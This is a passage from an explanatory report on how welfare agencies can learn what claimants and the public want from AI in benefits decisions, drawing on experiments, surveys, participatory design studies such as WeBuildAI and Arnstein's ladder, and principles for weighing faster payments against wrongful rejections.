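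In the third experiment, claimants cared no more about accuracy than other people did. This doesn't support the explanation that claimants resisted AI in the first two experiments because they had a greater fear of false rejection. They were also less interested in speed, which is surprising given how many people claim because they have run out of money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't recognise. The experiment varied only speed and accuracy, so it can't show what those things are.

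Perspective-taking errors were also less one-sided this time. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants valued speed (by 8.2 points) and accuracy (by 4.9 points). Claimants judged fairly well how much non-claimants valued speed, but underestimated by 8.0 points how much they valued accuracy.

The third experiment also shows that the wording of the first two was ambiguous. In those, participants read that an AI made, for example, 10% more false rejections, which the researchers treat as an increase of 10 percentage points. In the third, they told participants that staff wrongly rejected 30% of claims and that a 10% higher chance meant 33%, an increase of only 3 points.

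In the invented office, the AI halves the wait from eight weeks to four and raises false rejections from 10% to 15%. At 2.4 percentage points a week, saving four weeks makes up for an increase of 9.6 points, so the 5-point increase is easily worth it. At the third experiment's rate, halving the wait makes up for a relative increase of only about 10%, from 10% to 11%, so the same AI makes far too many errors. An agency that used an exchange rate from this research without checking its units could build a system that most participants would have disliked.

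### What the experiments leave out

All the participants came from Prolific, an online panel whose members answer surveys for small payments. The first American sample matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity, but it probably included few people who rarely use the internet, some of whom depend heavily on benefits. In Britain, the researchers counted someone as a claimant if they said they received Universal Credit. People whose claims had been refused, or who were too afraid of a false accusation to apply, therefore counted as non-claimants, though they might have the strongest views on false rejections.

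The first two experiments took place in 2022, before chatbots had made AI familiar to most people, so attitudes may well have changed since. The 2024 version of the paper also describes the first experiment as exploratory because the researchers had not registered their plan in advance, though they did for the British one.

None of the experiments offered participants an AI that made fewer mistakes than staff. AI has improved a lot since 2022, so an agency may soon have to choose between a public servant and a program that is both faster and more accurate. The British result for equal performance suggests that some people would still prefer the public servant, but no participant had to say how many extra errors they would accept to keep one. Participants also didn't consider wrongful flags, overpayments or the cost of staff, so the results are much more useful for decisions about eligibility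 than for setting a fraud threshold.

### Fairness between groups in food aid

People also have preferences about who gets help. In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) studied these preferences with GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for SNAP. The service finds applicants through Google adverts, and reaching a Spanish speaker costs more than reaching an English speaker. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but only about 7% of the applicants who came through the adverts used Spanish.

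The researchers first ran real adverts to measure the trade-off. In one version, spending the whole daily budget on English adverts would bring in about 36 English and 3 Spanish speakers, while spending it all on Spanish adverts would bring in 7 English and 13 Spanish speakers. Spending about 40% of the budget on Spanish adverts would achieve the 23% share but reduce the total from 39 applicants a day to about 31.

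They then asked 1,532 Democrats and Republicans to choose between pairs of budgets like these. Only about a quarter of Democrats and just under half of Republicans preferred the budget that brought in the most applicants. Most respondents were willing to help fewer people overall so that Spanish speakers got a larger share. Some of the opposition to this trade-off may have had little to do with efficiency, because Republicans were also the group most likely to favour English speakers in versions of the survey where English speakers cost more to reach.

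The answers changed when the researchers asked about individuals. Given a choice between recruiting one Spanish speaker and three or six English speakers, most people in both parties chose the English speakers. This question poses the same trade-off on a smaller scale, but without indicating how many Spanish speakers the service has already reached.

People who had ever received SNAP answered almost exactly like people who never had, and the gap between political parties was far larger. In the AI experiments, by contrast, claimants differed from others on speed and accuracy. One reason may be that claimants in those experiments were judging their own applications, while the advertising question was about how to reach other people. The survey was in English and did not set out to recruit SNAP recipients, so it may have missed the people with the most at stake. Even so, an agency shouldn't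 assume that claimants have a distinct view on every question.

### National surveys

National surveys reach a broader population than paid online panels, but they ask simpler questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, drawn from a randomly recruited panel. Researchers interviewed 222 people by phone, mostly people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk.

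Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, the lowest figure for any of the eight uses in the survey. While 47% thought this use would be beneficial, 59% were concerned about it, so at least some people held both views. Concern had risen from 44% two years earlier, the most notable increase in the survey, but the researchers questioned different people each time and advise caution about comparing the two years.

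The survey included extra people from households with an adjusted income of £1,500 a month or less, so that the results for this group would be reliable. Across the eight uses of AI, people on lower incomes were more likely than richer people to feel that their concerns outweighed the benefits, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as age and ethnicity. This fits claimants' greater reluctance in the experiments. But income is only a rough guide to who claims benefits, because many low earners receive none and some people on disability benefits have higher incomes.

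When the researchers asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 65% chose procedures for appealing against its decisions. Yet mentioning an appeal made no significant difference to people's ratings in the British experiment. These results are compatible, because the survey asked people directly whether appeals would help, and they could easily say yes without giving anything up. The experiment compared the ratings of people who had and hadn't heard about appeals, without drawing attention to the comparison. The experiment is probably the better guide to whether an appeal would change someone's mind about a particular program, while the survey is better evidence that people want appeals to exist.

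More recent surveys cover AI in general or in public services, and suggest that the public is still wary. A June 2026 poll of 2,055 adults for King's College London and RAi UK, a responsible AI research programme, found that people were becoming more cautious. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that political orientation shapes how people in Britain see the benefits and risks of AI. A politically skewed sample of claimants could therefore misrepresent claimants as a whole.

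Changes in opinion are also easy to misread. TechRound reports on a consultation about an AI tool for social care. Before the discussions, 13% of participants were satisfied with the existing process, and after workshops and testing, 74% felt that the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. The 61-point difference doesn't measure a rise in support, because participants were rating the existing process in the first case and the tool in the second.

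### When the best option is missing

A survey can only measure support for the options it includes. Everyone in the third experiment had to choose an AI program 30 times, even people who wanted no AI at all. Those people's choices show which program they disliked less.

Many people probably object to any use of AI in benefits. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults in which 41% said that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. Some might have agreed mainly because of one of those two claims, and the statement covers everything from hospitals to parking permits. But if even half of those people felt the same way about benefits, a survey that offered only AI programs would misrepresent about a fifth of the public.

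The first two experiments did let people choose a public servant, but they left out the mixed process from the invented office, in which the AI may approve claims and only staff may refuse them. Someone worried about a machine wrongly rejecting claims might have preferred that process to either option on the scale.

An agency's survey should include "do not build it" and any realistic alternative as options, and state the drawbacks of each. Rejecting the AI might mean a longer wait or a larger staff budget. If the survey doesn't mention these, people can reject the AI without considering what they would give up.

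### Expectations lowered by hardship

Even when every option is listed, people may ask for less than they need because they have stopped expecting more. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has adjusted it to fit what they think they can get. Someone who has waited months for every payment may no longer mind waiting, or may mind but not admit it.

This could explain why claimants gave speed so little weight in the third experiment. They may have learned to live with delays. Or they may have a well-informed view that a refusal is much worse than a delay, because they know how long it takes to overturn one. The data fit both explanations. If claimants have given up on prompt payment, an agency should make decisions faster than they ask for, but if they are right about refusals, it should give speed as little weight as they do.

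The experiment may have lowered people's expectations. The researchers told all participants that public servants wrongly reject 30% of claims. They had no realistic figure that would fit all benefits, so they chose one that matched what the public tends to guess. A participant given that figure might accept an AI that wrongly rejects 33% of claims, but might be appalled by the same rate if told that staff wrongly reject only 2%.

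Discounting adaptive preferences is risky too, because it lets officials dismiss any answer from claimants as a product of hardship. They can say that claimants who accept the AI have been worn down, and that bad experiences have made those who oppose it irrationally suspicious.

An agency can reasonably be more sceptical when people accept poor treatment than when they object to it, since hardship usually lowers expectations. Claimants' indifference to speed would then be more doubtful than their reluctance to use AI. The agency could also test for lowered expectations by telling half the respondents how quickly the best offices pay, or by comparing people in their first month on a benefit with people in their fifth year. If better information makes people ask for more, the original answers partly reflected resignation.

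### Why single comparisons can hide a wish for fairness

Researchers often learn what people want from pairwise comparisons, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options. A computer then looks for a rule that fits the choices. This method can miss something important if the comparisons concern individual cases, such as which of two applicants should get a grant.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) starts from value pluralism, the view that people hold several legitimate values that cannot all be reduced to one. A person may want a housing system to help the neediest, favour families with children and treat districts fairly. Some of these values apply to one case at a time. A housing officer can see which of two applicants has children without knowing about anyone else, but needs to know who gets the other homes to judge whether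 a decision is fair to a district.

Suppose an agency has two emergency grants, one this month and one next month. Each month it must choose between an applicant from district A and one from district B. A resident thinks each district should receive grants in proportion to its need, and district A has 55% of the need. Flanigan and Si measure proportionality by squaring the difference between each district's actual share and its target share, then adding the results. They make the total negative, so the best possible score is zero.

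| This month | Next month | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | −0.005 |
| B | A | −0.005 |
| A | A | −0.405 |
| B | B | −0.605 |

Suppose the resident wants districts A and B to get one grant each, but is asked in a survey only which district should get this month's grant. If next month's grant will go to B, choosing A now improves the score by 0.6. If next month's will go to A, choosing B now improves it by 0.4. A resident who gives both possibilities equal weight will answer A, and will answer A again about next month's grant for the same reason. The computer then selects district A for both grants, which the resident considers far worse than one each.

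If both districts had exactly half the need, the two possibilities would cancel out, and the resident's wish for fairness would have no effect on the answers. Flanigan and Si prove that when this happens for every question, no number of such comparisons can show how much the person cares about fairness. Any minor preference then decides the outcome. Suppose the resident gives 90% of the weight to an equal split and 10% to helping district A, where they have relatives. The answers reflect only the wish to help A, so the computer gives A both grants. By the resident's own standards, that scores 0.10 out of 1, while one grant each would score 0.95.

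The proof assumes that people give no special weight to any particular pattern of decisions in the other cases, but some patterns may well matter more to real people. A resident who believes that district A always gets everything will choose B. That answer contains information about fairness, but the computer can't interpret it correctly without data on what the resident believes about the other grants.

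The problem matters for fraud checks too. Someone may want disabled claimants to be wrongly flagged no more often than other claimants, but they can't express that by saying which of two claimants the agency should investigate.

The food aid survey shows how to avoid this. When Koenecke and colleagues asked people to weigh one Spanish speaker against several English speakers, most seemed to care only about the total. When they asked about entire advertising budgets, many people chose an option between the two extremes. Someone who gave every applicant in a group the same fixed value would always have chosen an extreme, so those people must have cared about the overall balance.

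The experiments on speed and accuracy also described entire programs, which in that respect made them better than questions about single claims. But participants saw only the total number of false rejections. Someone might accept 5% more false rejections if they were spread evenly, but refuse 1% more if they all fell on people with irregular work. The experiments could not record that preference.

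Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in their own words before they compare any cases. A computer would then use those priorities to interpret the comparisons. They haven't tested this with real participants. One difficulty is that a priority such as "treat districts fairly" could be expressed as several different formulas. The method would at least avoid treating people as indifferent to fairness just because they never got a chance to mention it.

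### Unstable answers and people who can't decide

Some people give different answers to the same question on different days. They may have changed their minds or guessed both times. They may also have a consistent wish that the questions can't capture, in which case their answers will look random when a computer tries to fit a simpler rule to them.

Instability matters less for groups than for individuals, since random variation partly averages out. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined how people's stated priorities relate to the chatbot answers they reward. It found that people differed from one another in stable ways, but estimates of what an individual wanted were hard to reproduce when they relied on a short history of that person's choices. A survey of 1,000 claimants could therefore give a good estimate of how much claimants value speed on average, but 10 questions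 to one claimant would be a poor basis for a personalised service.

People also give unstable answers when they are torn. Flanigan and Si analysed 20 interviews in which people had to decide who should receive a donated kidney. Eighteen of the 20 showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult. A survey that forces an answer records an undecided person's choice as if that person were certain.

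Flanigan and Si's model distinguishes two kinds of indecision by adding up a person's reasons for each option separately. A person is conflicted if they have strong, nearly balanced reasons on both sides, and indifferent if they have hardly any reason on either side. A claimant choosing between a four-week wait with more false rejections and an eight-week wait with fewer may well be conflicted, but the same claimant is probably indifferent between a letter on white paper and one on cream. On the 0 to 100 scale in the first two experiments, the claimant would give a rating of about 50 in both cases.

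Flanigan and Si simulated people who had to choose even when they were undecided, to measure how much harm forced answers do. Some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured whichever candidate was most like themselves. The computer's estimates of the weights these people gave to different considerations were off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions lost only 2.6% of the value at stake on average, at most, but 17 to 39% in the worst case, and the biggest loss came from people who favoured candidates like themselves. A benefits agency decides so many claims that it is likely to meet some of the unusual cases where a rule learned from forced answers goes badly wrong.

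Letting people say they can't decide also helped the computer learn their priorities faster. When someone is undecided, their reasons on each side must be close to balanced or very weak, which narrows down what their priorities could be. In one simulation with moderate indecision, the computer's error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though Flanigan and Si assumed that forced choices followed the standard model perfectly. It was 0.34 when the undecided answers were thrown away, because this removed the hardest questions from the data. With the "can't decide" option, about 25 questions, a realistic number to ask one person, were enough to bring the error below 0.05.

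These simulated people reported their indecision honestly. Real people might choose "can't decide" because they are tired or want to finish early, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that this could reduce the benefit. The computer also picked its questions to be as informative as possible, which a printed survey can't do. Knowing which kind of indecision people had made almost no difference to how well the computer learned. But an agency still has a reason to ask, because it can safely choose the cheaper option if claimants are indifferent, whereas if they are conflicted, the question needs more discussion before anyone sets a rule.

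## Bringing affected people into the design

Claimants may know things an agency would not think to ask about. In the 1960s, planners in Denver assumed poor residents, who paid high prices in local shops, needed lessons in how to spend their money. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood. A questionnaire about which lessons to offer would not have led them to change the plan in this way.

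The example comes from Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US government programme to renew poor neighbourhoods. Most of the cases in the article turned out worse than the one in Denver. An agency that wants claimants to help design a welfare AI system has to decide whom to invite and when, what to tell them, how much to pay them, and how much power to give them.

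### Whom to invite

An agency can choose panel members by lottery, which stops officials from picking people who will agree with them. If one adult in ten claims a benefit, a panel of 30 drawn from all adults will include about three claimants. If the agency draws from its own records instead, the whole panel will be people who have applied, including some whose claims it refused. Many people will decline, and those who accept probably have more free time. The agency can partly correct for this by inviting far more people than it needs, then drawing a final panel that matches claimants on age, disability and work history.

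Another method is to invite organisations, such as a claimants' union or a disability charity. They know the rules and can follow a project for years, but they may not speak for most claimants. Arnstein reports that most residents who took part in Model Cities were working-class and upwardly mobile, so their agreement was weak evidence of what the unemployed or the very poor wanted. It helps to know who chose an organisation's leaders and who can remove them.

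An agency can also choose people for their experiences, such as being falsely accused of fraud. They aren't meant to be typical, but they can show where a process goes wrong. This is also the best way to reach people who were too worried to apply. The research for Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) included people who struggled to get food but received none directly from the charity. A benefits agency could find such people through food banks and advice centres.

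The right method depends on the task. A lottery is a good way to choose a panel that must trade speed against accuracy on behalf of all claimants, while an organisation with a lawyer is better able to review a supplier's contract. An agency can use both.

### When to start, and what people need

*Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) discusses public participation in the scoping, design, adoption and implementation of algorithms. Scoping, which means deciding what problem to solve, is the easiest stage to leave people out of and probably the most important. In a study described in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Stapleton and colleagues found that parents saw child welfare algorithms as punitive and wanted software to help them fight the agency's decisions and evaluate its caseworkers. A panel that first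 meets after the agency has bought a risk model can discuss the model's threshold, but it is too late for the panel to ask for a different tool.

People can still stop a project from outside. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised and blocked an algorithm for predicting which children were at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, according to *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022). Involving affected people is also useful after launch, when real errors appear. Arnstein quotes an evaluation of Model Cities which found that almost nobody had planned for residents to have any influence at that stage.

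Participants need to know what their options are. In repeated surveys in poor American neighbourhoods, mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them didn't know what else they could have, and Arnstein suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. In Providence, Rhode Island, officials proposed four playgrounds for the white part of a mixed neighbourhood and two for the black part. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot. Most residents couldn't follow it, and they endorsed the plan, although federal observers saw fairer options within the budget.

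Software makes it harder for affected people to take part in design. Even the child welfare caseworkers in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) lacked an adequate understanding of the tools they used every day. A panel on a welfare AI system therefore needs to know how many false rejections and wrongful flags to expect under each option, and should preferably choose its own technical adviser.

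Participants also need money. Philadelphia's residents' organisation paid its leaders $7 a meeting, but most Model Cities residents did not know they could reclaim the cost of babysitting and transport. The agency should also make sure a fee will not reduce claimants' benefits. But pay won't make up for a process that changes nothing. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani and colleagues warn that repeated consultation without tangible results may cause fatigue. One woman in Arnstein's article complained that nothing came of the surveys, except that the interviewer earned $3 an hour and her washing didn't get done.

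### From being heard to having control

Arnstein mainly argues that participation achieves little for powerless people unless it gives them power. She ranks eight kinds of participation as rungs on a ladder. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented benefits office.

| Rung | Arnstein's category | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A claimants' organisation runs the office and sets its policy |
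| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Claimants hold most seats on the board that chooses the process |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Claimants and officials negotiate the choice under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few hand-picked claimants sit on the board, and officials can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials hold a survey or hearing, then decide |
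| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials send out a leaflet about the AI |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials run sessions to cure claimants of their distrust |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials put claimants on a committee so that they can cite its support |

Officials can ignore what they hear in a consultation, but in a partnership they have to negotiate. In Philadelphia, residents held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for their own planners and organisers. The committee had to settle its differences with residents before any plan could go to the city council, which kept a final veto under federal law. Residents had delegated power in New Haven, where they held 11 of 21 seats and controlled $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant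 degree, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands from residents.

Suppose the invented office plans to replace its staff process with the AI process, and convenes a panel of claimants. If the panel only has a right to be heard, it can object, but the office can ignore it. If it has a veto, it can keep the staff process, but applicants will still wait eight weeks. If it can amend the plan, it can propose the mixed process, which rejects no more people than staff do and takes six weeks. The power to amend may be more useful than a veto. But officials have less reason to take the panel's amendments seriously if it can't also reject the whole plan, so the two powers work best together.

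Arnstein admits that the ladder is a simplification, since neither officials nor poor residents all think alike. The article also lists arguments against community control, including higher costs, fragmented services and leaders who are as opportunistic as the officials they replaced. A higher rung isn't better for every decision. Claimants have a strong case for delegated power over how to trade speed against accuracy, but taxpayers have a stake in fraud checks, so a partnership seems fairer there. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a framework for AI in journalism, replaces the ladder with a grid that separates how deeply people take part from how much their participation covers. The grid suits benefits rather well, because a claimant might want a lot of power over the application form and none over the choice of supplier.

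### How WeBuildAI turned opinions into votes

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) made the most detailed attempt to put stakeholders' views directly into an algorithm. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops and caterers offer it surplus food, its dispatchers choose an organisation such as a food pantry to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. The dispatchers were overworked and often chose whatever was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to needier places could mean longer drives for volunteers.

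The charity emailed its contacts to find participants. The 23 participants were three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single participant) and six donors. All but one were white, and at least 14 had a degree. Participants earned $10 an hour, and 15 completed every session.

Lee and colleagues chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and how long ago an organisation had last received food. Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. A computer used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor. It could then score any organisation by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding the results.

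Many participants also wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. They could then revise their thinking and answer more questions. Finally, they saw both models as graphs, without knowing which was which. They also saw every test case where the two models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers. Ten chose the model the computer had learned, and five chose the rule they had written.

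What people seemed to want depended partly on how they were asked. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but her answers about pairs of organisations favoured short journeys. She kept the model learned from her answers because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. A participant from a recipient organisation chose his written rule, even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow principles and not case-by-case reactions.

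Flanigan and Si showed that pairwise comparisons can hide a person's wish for fairness across many decisions. WeBuildAI partly avoided this problem because participants could see how much food each organisation had recently received. Someone who wanted food spread evenly could express that by choosing the organisation that had received less.

All but one of the participants who gave a view thought that some groups should have more influence than others. Lee and colleagues then averaged their suggestions for dividing the votes among the groups, and split each group's votes equally among its members.

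| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Each staff member therefore had about five times as many votes as a person from a recipient organisation. Participants favoured staff because staff knew the whole operation, an argument based on expertise rather than on how much anyone had at stake. The people who ate the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the food reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at recipient organisations represented their interests. Leaving out the people who ate the food is a serious gap, given how poorly non-claimants guessed claimants' views in the experiments on AI and benefits. Lee and colleagues planned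 to include them in a later version.

For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations, a voting rule combines the rankings into one list, and a dispatcher sees the top twelve and decides where the donation goes. Lee and colleagues tested the software on 1,760 past donations. With it, the typical organisation would have received four donations in five months instead of two, and the most favoured one would have received 20 instead of 59. The typical donation would have gone to an area with a poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and travelled 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

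These are good results, but they come from a simulation, which can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from participation. On a scale where 0 means every organisation gets the same amount and 100 means one gets everything, the dispatchers scored 68 and the software 42, but picking organisations at random scored 32. Almost any method that didn't rely on a busy dispatcher's memory would have spread the food more evenly. Lee and colleagues did not test a model built by staff alone, which would have shown what the other groups added.

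The clearest benefit was what staff learned about volunteers and each other. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave the needs of recipient organisations just as much weight. Staff also found that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a similar vote could govern newer AI systems that combine models from many contributors. But the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally, so nobody has yet tried such a vote on these systems.

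### What parents and social workers thought was fair

Child welfare agencies use software to estimate which children are at risk of abuse or neglect. In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) report on US workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare services, agency employees and service providers. Their discomfort with algorithms came largely from a general distrust of the existing system. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) describes workshops in which families and workers objected that tools that look only for what is wrong with a family perpetuate bias. If claimants distrust a benefits agency for similar reasons, a more accurate model may not reassure them much.

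In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked more precise questions of far fewer people. They interviewed eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents. In video calls of about 90 minutes, participants explored artificial cases based on data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Participants compared pairs of children, looked at how the software treated different groups, and explained their thinking.

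Cheng and colleagues asked about three definitions of fairness for each of five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race. Under "unawareness", the software ignores the characteristic. Under "statistical parity", it labels the same share of each group high-risk. Under "equalised odds", it makes each kind of error at the same rate in each group. Suppose 40 of 100 infants and 20 of 100 teenagers are really at risk. Software that identified exactly those children would satisfy equalised odds but not statistical parity. To satisfy statistical parity by labelling 30 in each group, it would have to miss 10 infants and wrongly flag 10 teenagers.

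Participants supported equalised odds in 67% of their answers, statistical parity in 43% and unawareness in 42%. Many thought it was a good goal for groups to have similar rates of high-risk labels, but said a difference did not prove unfairness because the real risk might differ between groups. They split evenly on whether the software should ignore race. Some wanted it to do so to keep out prejudice, while others thought it needed to consider race to correct for past discrimination. Only two of the twelve wanted it to ignore age, which matters because a very young child can't tell anyone about abuse.

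Support for equalised odds was also weaker than it looks. Participants generally did not want to make the software less accurate for one group to match another, although that is sometimes the only way to equalise the odds. Some answered whether equal error rates would be enough for fairness and others whether an agency should have to enforce them, so an agency that just counted the answers would have combined replies to different questions.

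Cheng and colleagues found no clear difference between parents and social workers, but a sample of four parents and eight students could easily have missed one. They recruited the parents through social media and parent groups, without requiring that an agency had investigated them. Parents in the study by Stapleton and colleagues wanted tools for fighting the agency, and so questioned the purpose of the software. Participants who only discuss how to make a risk score fair may never raise that question.

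Twelve participants compared 14 pairs of individual cases and all agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. Better interviews can reveal the reasons for such disagreements, but someone still has to settle them.

### Mapping a Dutch benefits system

Participants can also look for weaknesses in an existing system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues studied Avola, which caseworkers in a Dutch city use to judge who is eligible for benefits. Avola applies legal rules written into it by people and does not learn from data, so it isn't strictly a welfare AI system, but it can cause the same false rejections.

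The study involved eight people: four from the municipality, two from the office of the municipal ombudsman, which handles citizens' complaints, and two from civil society organisations. Six attended three-hour mapping workshops. Each received a large printed diagram of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, based mainly on the city's public register of algorithms. They worked alone for 40 minutes, adding missing parts and questions, then continued with others for another 40. The researchers merged the six maps and worked out how the safeguards could fail.

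Municipal staff added to the map the politicians who approve such systems. Civil society staff asked who had carried out the risk assessments and what happened to error reports. Ombudsman staff added the least, because they care more about what happens to a person than about how a system works. One of them pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

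In one failure the researchers identified, Avola recommends a refusal based on out-of-date personal data, the caseworker trusts it because it "implements the law", and an entitled person gets nothing. If the city handles complaints one at a time, nobody notices a pattern. The city let the researchers read its internal rights assessment, which described errors as so marginal that "no number can be attached" to them. Nobody could have learned from the public register that the city had no error rate.

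The workshops uncovered real problems, but de Troya and colleagues report no resulting change to Avola. They also list no claimants or caseworkers among the participants, although the main danger they describe depends on how caseworkers behave. They defend inviting intermediaries by saying that these people have the expertise to examine technical documents and help citizens seek redress. That is a good reason to invite an ombudsman, but it doesn't justify leaving out everyone who uses the system or depends on its decisions.

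### When participation legitimises a decision already made

The most common criticism of participation is that it can make a decision look fair without changing it. In New Haven, officials wrote a proposal and then held a meeting about it with 300 residents. One official told the residents that the meeting was an example of "participation in planning" and, to prove it, asked for a show of hands on each part of the proposal, such as a health clinic.

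Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the problem back to British colonial rule in Africa, which used the authority of local chiefs to appear participatory. They also cite Sloane and colleagues' warning about "participation-washing", where an organisation exaggerates how much say people had, involves them badly, or uses their voices to support aims it had already chosen. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* similarly warns that public input can serve as permission for bad outcomes.

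Participants in WeBuildAI came to trust the algorithm and the charity more, and eight of them became more sympathetic to the charity, before the software had allocated any real donations. These changes are welcome if the system deserves their trust. But an agency could be tempted to hold a friendly workshop whose results it plans to ignore, because that could produce some of the same goodwill.

An agency might even leave affected people out of the design. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes software that balances stakeholders' preferences, which can be collected from them or "synthesized". Synthesized preferences may be fine for testing, but a benefits agency that used them would have a system that appeared to represent claimants although none had taken part. Calling the design "participatory" does little to rule this out, since *The Participatory Turn in AI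 Design* (2023) found that participatory practice varies widely and lacks shared principles.

Birhane and colleagues still want more participation, provided that organisers are clear about its purpose and who benefits. They argue that projects fail when they rely only on experts and elites. Young, in *Participatory AI*, adds that affected people can direct developers to problems they face, rather than problems imposed from above. The Denver residents did this through a consultation, which Arnstein would place only on the fourth rung.

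A weak process can do harm, as critics say, because it uses up people's time and gives officials an excuse. But if claimants were left out, the agency would go back to guessing what they want. The better remedy is for the agency to publish, before the first meeting, which decisions are still open and what it will do if participants reject the plan. Without that commitment, it can hear a clear objection and carry on, as Amsterdam did when it piloted Smart Check despite opposition from its Participation Council, which included benefit recipients.

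### Signs that participation had an effect

The dates of meetings and decisions help show whether claimants influenced a system. If the agency signed a contract for the software before it first met claimants, the claimants probably had no influence over whether to buy it. Attendance figures and participants' satisfaction are very weak evidence of influence, since people can enjoy a workshop even if it doesn't change the design.

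The best evidence that participants influenced a design is a change that the agency did not originally want. Philadelphia's application for Model Cities money gave residents a weak advisory role until they wrote a replacement section, which the city then submitted word for word. An outsider can look for such changes by comparing dated drafts of a plan. If nothing changed, participants may have liked the original, so a list of what they asked for, with the agency's reasons for each refusal, also helps. An agency's account is harder to believe if it won't let participants publish their own.

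It is also worth finding out whether anything would have changed if participants had said no. If not, they were at best consulted, whatever the agency called the process.

A system like WeBuildAI allows a more exact test, because anyone with the models can remove one group's votes and rank the same cases again. If removing the recipient organisations' 24% of the votes changed the first choice for only five of the 1,760 donations, their votes would have had almost no effect on the result. That could just mean they agreed with everyone else, so the test should focus on donations where the groups disagreed.

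## Choosing a principle for settling the conflict

Good surveys and workshops can show an agency what people want, but people will still want different things. To settle the conflict without siding with whoever complains loudest, the agency needs a distributive principle, a general rule about when gains to some people justify losses to others.

The table shows how many weeks of payment each applicant would gain or lose under the invented office's AI process and its mixed process, compared with leaving every decision to staff.

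| | 850 people whom every process pays | 50 people whom only the AI process rejects | 100 people whom every process rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI process | +4 weeks each | −52 weeks each | 0 | +800 weeks |
| Mixed process | +2 weeks each | +2 weeks each | 0 | +1,800 weeks |

These figures count a week's wait and a week's lost payment equally, which is reasonable if the office never backdates payments. They also assume that the benefit lasts a year, that nobody wins an appeal, that every applicant needs the money equally, and that staff time is free.

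### The greatest total benefit

One principle is to choose the process with the largest net gain, no matter who gains and who loses. The AI process saves 850 people four weeks each (3,400 weeks) but costs 50 people a year's payment each (2,600 weeks), a net gain of 800 weeks compared with staff. The mixed process saves 900 people two weeks each and adds no rejections, so it ranks first with a net gain of 1,800 weeks.

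This order depends heavily on the assumptions. If the office backdated payments, a week's wait would do less harm than a week's lost payment. The AI process would rank below staff if the wait did less than about 76% as much harm. Quick appeals would help the AI process, which would rank above even the mixed process if the 50 people won their appeals and lost fewer than 32 weeks of payments each. An office that follows this principle therefore has to find out how long wrongly rejected people go without money.

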